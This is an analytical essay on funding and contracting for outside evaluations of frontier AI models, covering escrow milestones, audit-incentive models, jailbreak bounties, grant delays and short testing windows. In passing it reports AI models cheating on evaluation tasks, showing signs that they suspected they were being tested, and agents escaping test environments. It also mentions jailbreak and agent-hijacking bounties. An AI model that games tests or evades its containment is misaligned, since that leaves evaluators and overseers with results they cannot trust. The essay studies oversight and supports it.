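If the developer alone decides whether a report is acceptable, it can call a damaging report incomplete and hold back the final instalment. A payment meant for delivery then depends on whether the developer likes the report. Even without an outright refusal, repeated requests for revision would put similar pressure on an evaluator that is short of cash.

The developer can spot errors that the checker needs to know about, such as the evaluator testing the wrong version or mistaking a software fault for a refusal. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. A contract could give the developer ten working days to send comments to both the evaluator and the checker, and treat silence as acceptance.

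A government or foundation could do the checking, but many lack the expertise. Another evaluator is more likely to have it, but two organisations that regularly check each other's work may go easy on each other. A competitor might be too harsh, in the hope of winning the next contract. Drawing the checker at random from a list agreed at the start reduces both risks, though not by much in a field with only a few qualified organisations.

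It also helps to limit the checker to deciding whether the evaluator followed the protocol and whether the logs support the reported numbers. Two competent teams can agree on both points and still disagree about how dangerous a model is, so payment shouldn't depend on whether the checker shares the evaluator's judgment of the danger.

### A $500,000 engagement

Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard fails in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts to get help with a cyber attack. The developer pays $500,000 into escrow for an outside test, with $450,000 for the evaluator and $50,000 for the checker.

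| Date | Milestone | Payment | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Both sides sign, and the evaluator starts preparing | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| 15 March | Protocol agreed and deposited | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 April | Access confirmed | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 May | Runs finished and logs deposited | $125,000 | $325,000 |
| 22 May | Report delivered | $75,000 | $400,000 |
| 19 June | Check completed | $50,000 to the evaluator, $50,000 to the checker | $500,000 |

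The last instalment is 11 per cent of the evaluator's fee. That is enough to make the evaluator take the check seriously, but small enough that a slow check shouldn't leave it unable to pay its staff.

If the checker finds honest mistakes, the evaluator should be able to correct them and still collect the instalment. Otherwise it would have a reason to hide them. SecureBio, for example, publishes corrections to its reports when it finds errors or changes its mind. If an evaluator fabricated data, however, the contract could require it to repay earlier instalments too.

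Suppose the developer is withholding access on 1 April, when the evaluator has received $150,000 and has staff waiting. The contract could pay the evaluator $25,000 a week from escrow for up to four weeks. If access still hasn't arrived by 29 April, the evaluator can leave with $250,000 in total.

The other $250,000 shouldn't automatically return to the developer, because a developer that expected a bad result could then save half the fee by blocking the test. The evaluator shouldn't get it either, because it would then earn its full fee without testing anything. The escrow agent could pass the money to a fund for other evaluations, or an arbitrator could return it to the developer if there was a good reason for blocking the test, such as cancelling the model. In either case, the contract must give the evaluator the right to publish what access the developer promised and failed to provide.

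The evaluator should receive its full fee even if the result is inconclusive. Suppose the safeguard fails in 12 of 300 attempts, or 4 per cent. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 7 per cent, so the test can't establish whether the developer's claim is right. If the evaluator lost money on unclear results, it would be tempted to report them as clear.

Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 1,500 attempts. The payer could set aside money for more runs, but someone other than the evaluator should decide whether to spend it, because an evaluator that earns more from extra runs has a reason to find the first ones inconclusive.

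### Bounties and "vigilant" payments

Payment on delivery doesn't reward an evaluator for skill at finding problems. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study two ways a government could reward that skill when it can't tell good auditors from poor ones.

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the rules. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good detection tools. Companies see that choice, and each one either always develops AI safely, never does, or does so only when its auditor has invested in the tools. Companies compete for a large prize. Skipping safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize, and an unsafe company that gets caught has to slow down.

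The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. It could instead pay every auditor and take the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour, a scheme Bova and colleagues call "Vigilant Incentives".

In their main example, a good auditor detects unsafe behaviour 60 per cent of the time and a poor one never does. Being good costs 1 unit more than being poor, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. The auditors' payoffs are then:

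| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant, good auditor | Vigilant, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a detection rate of 0.6, a good auditor facing unsafe companies expects a bounty of 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which doesn't cover its extra cost of 1. Under the vigilant scheme, it expects to keep only 0.6² × 1.2 = 0.43. The model squares the detection rate, apparently because the auditor has to catch both competing companies to keep its payment.

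The bottom row shows why bounties fail. In this example, the risk of disaster is 60 per cent and a company can develop AI one and a half times as fast by skipping safety. If its competitor is unsafe and the auditor is poor, the company earns 30 units by being unsafe and loses 1 by being safe. With a good auditor, it earns about 25 by being unsafe and 39 by being safe. Companies therefore learn to be safe around good auditors, so those auditors catch nobody and collect no bounty, however large it is.

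A vigilant payment rewards an auditor for deterring companies from unsafe behaviour. It must exceed the extra cost of being a good auditor rather than a poor one, divided by 1 − *q*², where *q* is the chance that a poor auditor detects unsafe behaviour. If that extra cost is 1 unit, the payment must be more than 1 unit when poor auditors catch nothing and more than 1.33 units when they catch half of unsafe companies.

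Bova and colleagues modelled how the market would develop over time by assuming that auditors and companies mostly imitate their more successful peers and occasionally try something new. With bounties, no auditor invested in good tools in the long run, and companies stayed unsafe even where society would have been better off if they were safe. With vigilant payments, many auditors invested, and unsafe behaviour fell but didn't disappear. When every company is always safe, a poor auditor earns 1.2 units and a good one only 0.2, so auditors stop investing and some companies become unsafe again.

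The later journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), adds tests of how fragile these results are. Paying 20 per cent of the incentive as a bounty was enough to make the vigilant scheme fail, though 10 per cent did little harm. Auditing was also less effective with ten AI companies than with 50, which is a serious limitation for frontier AI because it has fewer than ten leading developers.

The scheme also assumes that audits are compulsory, that companies can tell which auditors are good, and that nobody colludes, which makes it look easier than it would be. The government would have to discover what an auditor missed, which requires some of the expertise it was paying the auditor to provide. Recovering the auditor's fee won't achieve much if the first sign of a missed danger is a catastrophe.

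Auditors may also refuse to take part if one missed fault could ruin them. The table shows that a good auditor loses money when companies are always unsafe, even though it does its job as well as it can. A vigilant payment penalizes missed faults but not false alarms, so a real auditor might protect its fee by reporting anything doubtful. An evaluation contract could reduce both problems by taking money back only when the evaluator failed to follow its protocol, and by having the checker look for false alarms as well as missed faults.

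### Developers' bounties for broken safeguards

Developers already pay bounties for failures in their own safeguards. The largest are for "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that make a model answer a wide range of dangerous questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The maximum was $15,000 when Anthropic first used bounties to test a safeguard it had not yet deployed, and Anthropic later raised it to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

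OpenAI has used a stricter pass mark. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could earn $10,000. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

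Paying only the first person to succeed encourages speed, but the second person has little reason to report a different jailbreak that works just as well. Anthropic avoids this by paying for each new jailbreak, although someone then has to decide which ones are new.

OpenAI (2026) also runs a broader bounty for safety problems in its products. An attack that hijacks a user's AI agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. SecurityWeek reports that the bounty pays up to $7,500 for serious problems that researchers can reproduce consistently.

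In all these programmes the developer both judges the work and pays for it. Anthropic scores answers on an internal rubric at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI decides whether to pay for partial successes. This is less worrying than in an audit, because a jailbreak either works or doesn't, and a developer that runs a bounty presumably wants to fix what it finds. But participants in Anthropic's programme sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed. If Anthropic wrongly rejected a claim, the participant couldn't publish the jailbreak as proof without the company's consent.

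Bounties are cheap for developers because most participants earn nothing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000. A single full award would have come to at most $5 per hour worked across all participants. In another Anthropic challenge, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000, or about $162 per participant, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. People with other jobs may enjoy such contests, but an evaluator can't rely on such unlikely winnings to employ staff.

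Bounties fail in the model above, but these programmes may not. Bova points out that companies set up bug bounties themselves and generally aren't punished for what participants find, so they have no reason to hide from good testers. The problem in the model could appear if a regulator began to penalise developers over bounty results. A bounty also can't show that a company complies with a standard, since nobody has to search the parts of the system that the prizes don't cover.

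### Public bounties and milestone grants

Britain's AI Security Institute offered bounties for new tests rather than for finding faults. In late 2024 it invited outsiders to propose evaluations of whether AI systems could work independently in dangerous ways, such as copying themselves across the internet. Technical staff reviewed each proposal, and applicants whose ideas passed received £2,000 for computing before they built anything. The institute then paid the full bounty only if the finished test met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test, and more for exceptional work.

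The early £2,000 covered builders' computing costs, but they still risked their time. The institute reduced that risk by promising feedback along the way and early information about each applicant's chances.

METR has indefinitely paused a similar bounty for tasks. METR's *Quality Assurance* explains that most submissions needed a documented trial in which a human attempted the task with the same resources an AI agent would have. Such a trial can reveal missing files that make a task impossible, or a loophole that lets an agent cheat. It is a good model for verifying evaluators' work because it checks whether the test is valid without measuring how well any AI performs on it.

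The institute's Challenge Fund supports research on AI safety and security with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025). Under the terms in an earlier notice, *AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute paid at the end of the project, once it had approved a final report, so all of a researcher's money could depend on one decision by the funder. The institute would consider part-payments at milestones, which could reduce that dependence.

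After three months, following complaints from applicants about cash flow, the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced a switch to monthly payments in arrears. Researchers must submit milestone reports to be paid, though in exceptional cases they can get one payment in advance. If a one-year, £120,000 grant were paid in equal monthly amounts, each payment decision would put £10,000 at stake rather than the full amount. The institute's Alignment Project also pays monthly in arrears.

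### Work that is hard to count

Paying for outputs may push evaluators towards tests that are easy to count. An evaluator that makes 300 attempts to break a safeguard can show the checker 300 log entries, while a researcher who spends three weeks reading a model's reasoning may produce one paragraph or nothing.

In an evaluation described in OpenAI's playbook, Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered correctly, which suggested that it wasn't hiding its abilities. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested in 52 per cent of the samples and in none of the comparison samples. A contract that paid only for scores would have left out this evidence from the model's reasoning.

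Bounties are even narrower. OpenAI's broader safety bounty will consider problems outside its listed categories, but only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This rules out such problems when nobody yet knows how to fix them, and some of the most important problems in AI safety have no known fix.

A milestone contract can include open-ended work by paying for time. At AVERI's budget per staff member, two researchers would cost about $107,000 for six weeks, roughly a fifth of the $500,000 engagement. They would deliver dated notes on the ideas they pursued, the material they examined and the requests the developer refused. The checker would confirm that the notes match the access records, but would not judge the work by how many problems the researchers found.

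A lazy researcher could fill in such notes with little effort, so paying for time requires more trust than paying for test runs. The client can limit its risk by starting with a short contract, though that brings back the worry about renewal.

Some valuable research, such as METR's trial of AI coding tools, belongs under general-support grants rather than contracts with developers, because with a grant the evaluator doesn't have to persuade anyone in advance that the question is worth asking.

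## How late payments and slow administration interrupt oversight

An evaluator may get only a week with an unreleased model, while funders often take two months or more to decide on an application. This mismatch does no harm if the evaluator already has staff, tests and cash when the model arrives, but an evaluator still waiting for money may have to run fewer tests or turn the work down.

### Days to test and months to fund

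The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. The list also omits the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed.

| Model | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
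| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, and AEF-1 has a similar norm for substantially novel systems. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which just meets that norm. This is the longest documented access to any recent model on the list. UK AISI had less than a sixth of the recommended time with Claude Opus 4.6.

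Testing periods seem to have shortened as developers release models faster. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. METR had longer to test o3 and a smaller model, with 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's own.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build tools to suit the model or rerun failed tests. They have to rely on what they prepared beforehand, which makes surprises hard to handle. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the estimated length of task it could complete ranged from about 11 hours, with cheating counted as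 failure, to more than 270 hours, with cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. A better estimate would probably have required new tasks, and an evaluator can't build many in a week.

Funders work to much longer timetables. Those of Britain's AI Security Institute are public in the original notice for its *AISI Challenge Fund*, on its later *Grants* page, and in *How to apply*, which covers its Alignment Project. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gave the dates for another of the institute's programmes, on AI's risks to society. The Foresight Institute offers private grants for AI security through its *Request for Proposals*.

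| Funding programme | Period | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge Fund, original terms | Application to decision | Up to 24 weeks, plus time to write a full proposal |
| Challenge Fund, later terms | Application to decision | About 8 to 10 weeks |
| Alignment Project, first round | Deadline to decision | 8 to 10 weeks |
| UK systemic safety grants | Deadline to confirmation | About 9 weeks |
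| Foresight Institute | Quarterly deadline to decision | 8 weeks |

These are targets, so applicants may have waited longer. Someone who misses a Foresight deadline by a day has to wait three months for the next one, which brings the total wait for a decision to about five months. For the European AI Office's contract on biological and other weapons risks, about five months passed between the deadline for bids and the announcement of the winner.

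Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 56 days after Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after that. Under the Challenge Fund's original terms, a researcher who applied on the day of the first launch could still have been waiting for a decision after the other two. Most of these grants pay for research rather than tests of a particular model, so the researcher wouldn't necessarily have missed anything. But an evaluator that needed the grant to hire people would have had to test all three models with its existing staff.

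Security clearances for government work often take months as well. Contract terms can delay publication after the tests are over. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had seen sensitive information. METR had an informal understanding that the review covered only confidentiality, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The length of the review isn't public, but an evaluator that needs such approval can finish its tests on time and still publish after the model's release.

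### A $1 million reserve and a 90-day invoice

Late payment can put an evaluator out of business even when it has plenty of work. An evaluator that spends $400,000 a month, with $1 million in reserve and no other income, will run out of money after about 75 days if a client takes 90 days to pay a $1.2 million invoice.

| Time since the invoice | Total spent | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
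| 1 month | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| 2 months | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 2½ months | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 3 months, just before payment | $1,200,000 | −$200,000 |

The client owes the evaluator more than enough to cover its costs, but the evaluator can't pay its staff for the last two weeks. To avoid this, it needs a reserve equal to its monthly costs multiplied by the number of months between the start of unpaid work and the payment. If the job took a month, the reserve would be $400,000 × 4 = $1.6 million. If the client paid within 30 days, $800,000 would be enough.

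Sensible managers cut spending before the cash runs out, usually by postponing hiring and large purchases. Suppose an evaluator plans to hire two biologists and buy $100,000 worth of tokens with a payment it expects on 1 March, but the money arrives on 1 June. The biologists have to give their current employers two months' notice, so they can't start until August. In July, before they start, a developer offers the evaluator a week with its new model.

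The evaluator can still give the model its existing set of biology questions. But it has nobody to run an uplift study, and it had no tokens for the long agent tests it wanted to prepare in spring. It can run the narrower test or decline, and the developer can release the model either way. If the money had come on time, the biologists would have started in May and been available for the July test.

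METR has said that fundraising limits its recruitment to some degree. Understaffing could weaken a legal duty. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator. If late funding leaves the few qualified organisations with no staff to spare, a developer could honestly claim this exemption.

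### The AI Safety Fund's change of administrator

None of the cases below shows that a late payment caused an evaluator to miss evaluating a frontier model. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, because evaluation contracts are usually confidential and evaluators may not want to disclose financial problems.

In the closest documented case, the evaluator ran short of time, and there is no sign that money played a part. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. The model launched on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

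The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists pay for together, suffered a serious administrative failure. The fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, closed on 20 January 2025, and a similar request on AI agents closed on 31 January. On 12 May the fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute (2025), announced that it was closing after 28 years. It had run out of money, planned to lay off most of its staff and hoped to finish winding down by the end of September.

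The Frontier Model Forum, which took over the fund, named the 11 new grantees on 11 December, nearly 11 months after the biosecurity deadline. Meridian's collapse may have caused much of that wait, but Meridian had already held the biosecurity proposals for 16 weeks when it announced its closure (the Forum dates the announcement to June). The Forum wrote in its December notice that the grantees "have received" the money, so some may have been at work for months.

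The delay may have made some of the research outdated. The list of test windows includes seven releases between the January deadline and the December announcement, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A team that had proposed to study the best model of January 2025 would have had to change its plans or publish results about an old model. The delay is unlikely to have prevented any tests before release, because the first round of grants was only for research on models that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The request on AI agents also specified deployed versions.

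The fund had completed useful work by then. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that SecureBio's test of virology skills and a benchmark on bacterial threats were finished. But Meridian's closure shows a weakness in pooled funds. They protect evaluators from an annoyed developer by putting another organisation between the two, and that organisation can run out of cash. A fund could reduce this risk by keeping grant money separate from the administrator's own money and choosing a replacement administrator in advance.

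### Shutdowns and cuts in the United States

When Congress fails to pass a budget in time, federal agencies that rely on yearly funding, such as CAISI, must stop most work that doesn't protect life or property. A shutdown in 2025 lasted 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November, about six times as long as a typical test window.

CAISI may plausibly have missed or postponed tests during those weeks, but this is unproven. Some of its staff may have kept working, because agencies can exempt people whose work they consider essential. CAISI did get a week with Claude Opus 4.5, which launched 12 days after the shutdown ended, so any interruption was short. METR, which doesn't depend on Congress for funding, received its first version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November, during the shutdown, and had preliminary findings ten days later.

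NIST, CAISI's parent agency, dismissed dozens of recently hired employees in early 2025 as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. The effect on model testing is unclear. CAISI went on to test both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A larger team might have learned more from the same week of testing, but outsiders have no way to tell. The removal of CAISI's new head in April 2026 may also have disrupted its work.

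*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes another American effort, the TRAINS taskforce. The institute that later became CAISI launched it in November 2024 so that experts from several agencies could jointly test for national security risks. Ho and colleagues question whether such efforts will last. A taskforce that borrows its experts from other agencies can lose them when any of those agencies faces cuts.

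The US National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 research grants in the spring of 2025. Many concerned diversity or misinformation, so the cancellations are poor evidence about frontier AI testing. But they show that a government can end a grant a researcher was counting on.

Britain's Challenge Fund is better evidence on slow payment. The fund originally paid only at the end of a project, which probably deterred some smaller organisations. The AI Security Institute switched to monthly payments with such organisations in mind. By then, however, it had received more than a hundred applications in three months, and it didn't report losing any particular project because of the original rule.

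### Remedies and their costs

Each remedy shortens a different part of the wait, and some move the cost from the evaluator to the payer.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payment | The evaluator has cash before it starts | The payer may lose the money if the work fails |
| Standing framework contract | Both sides settle the terms before a model arrives | Months of negotiation at the start, and newcomers may have to wait for the next contract |
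| Retainer | A team stays available between tests | The client pays for idle time, and the evaluator depends on it more |
| Bridge loan | The evaluator can pay its staff until an expected payment arrives | Interest, and a debt if the payment never comes |
| Multi-year grant | The evaluator applies for renewal less often | The funder can't easily drop a weak evaluator |
| Fast grant | The funder decides within days | The funder has less time for checks |
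| Statutory payment deadline | The client must pay soon after the invoice | Little help before the invoice, when many delays occur |
| Release waits for the evaluation | The test window stays open | The developer loses time, and the evaluator gains power over the release |

In the cash-flow example, an advance of 25 per cent, or $300,000, would cover the shortfall and leave the evaluator with $100,000 when the rest of the money arrived. A two-week loan of $200,000 at 10 per cent a year would also cover it and would cost less than $800.

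A lender will cover a late payment only if it believes the payment is coming. It may accept a signed contract with a large developer as proof, but probably not an application that a foundation is still considering. Loans also can't save an organisation with no future income. The Meridian Institute looked for bridge funds only so that it could close in an orderly way.

A retainer of $150,000 a month would reduce the evaluator's monthly shortfall to $250,000, so its reserve would last four months instead of two and a half. But one client would then provide more than a third of the evaluator's budget, well above the 15 per cent cap in some accounting rules. A retainer is therefore safer from a pooled fund or government than from a developer.

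The American Prompt Payment Act generally gives federal agencies 30 days to pay a valid invoice and makes them pay interest if they are late. European law has similar rules for public authorities. If the client in the example paid on day 30, the evaluator would still have $600,000 in the bank. But if the client paid 60 days late, interest at 10 per cent a year would come to only about $20,000, and the evaluator would run out of money before receiving it. A client can also delay the start of the 30 days by disputing the invoice.

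Standard contracts save time before the work starts. The AI Security Institute uses one for the Alignment Project grants it funds. Applicants have a week to sign and can't negotiate the terms. This avoids weeks of legal work, but researchers can't ask for stronger publication rights. A framework contract is more flexible because the two sides can negotiate those rights once, when no release is imminent, and then arrange each test in a few days.

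An evaluator can't do four weeks' work in three days, even if it is paid promptly. Only the developer, or a law, can secure enough time by delaying the release until the evaluation is done. A rule requiring that delay would also give the developer a strong reason to get the evaluator paid. If a new model would bring in $2 million a day, a four-week delay would postpone $56 million of income, far more than a $500,000 evaluation fee.

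However, an evaluator that can block a release by being slow has a lot of power, and the developer would press it to hurry. The wait should therefore be limited, for example to 20 business days after the evaluator gets full access, and extended only if a second organisation agrees. The evaluator may also need a few days at the end to repeat its main tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a model can change significantly in the last 20 business days, so the version the evaluator tested may differ from the one the public gets.

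Oversight that doesn't depend on release dates is easier to fit around slow payments. A developer in Illinois will know a year ahead that it needs an audit, which leaves time for contracts and vetting. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments before receiving meaningful outside scrutiny. Embedded evaluators could examine such systems between releases. But they need monthly salaries, and if the money stopped for three months, nobody from outside would be watching.

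### Checks that take time

Some of the delay comes from checks that protect the funder and the public. The British institute investigates applicants before it funds them, and the AI Safety Fund requires them to comply with its conflict-of-interest policy. A funder in a hurry may skip these steps or do them badly. Fast Grants, a Covid-19 research programme that began in 2020, promised decisions within 48 hours. In that time a funder can read a short proposal and call a referee, but it will struggle to find out whether the evaluator's director owns shares in the developer or is discussing a job there. It will also be tempted to rely on people it already knows.

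Reading contracts carefully also takes time. Ho and colleagues describe how a law school with its own AI governance experts nearly licensed an AI product on terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The supplier removed the ban after last-minute negotiations. An evaluator that signs a contract overnight to meet a one-week window could easily miss a clause about who approves its report.

Paying in advance weakens checks on how the evaluator spends the money. A client can make the evaluator correct its mistakes by holding back the last instalment. If the client has already paid in full, it has to ask for a refund, and the evaluator may have spent the money.

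Funders can avoid much of this conflict between speed and care by doing the slow checks early. A fund could examine an evaluator's accounts, security and financial interests once a year, then ask only about changes when a model arrives. It could release $50,000 within three days for tokens and staff time, and pay the rest after checking the evaluator for ties to the model's developer. If one in twenty of those first payments were wasted, the average loss would be $2,500 per payment. New evaluators would still need the full check before their first job, so the fund would have to invite them to apply well in advance.
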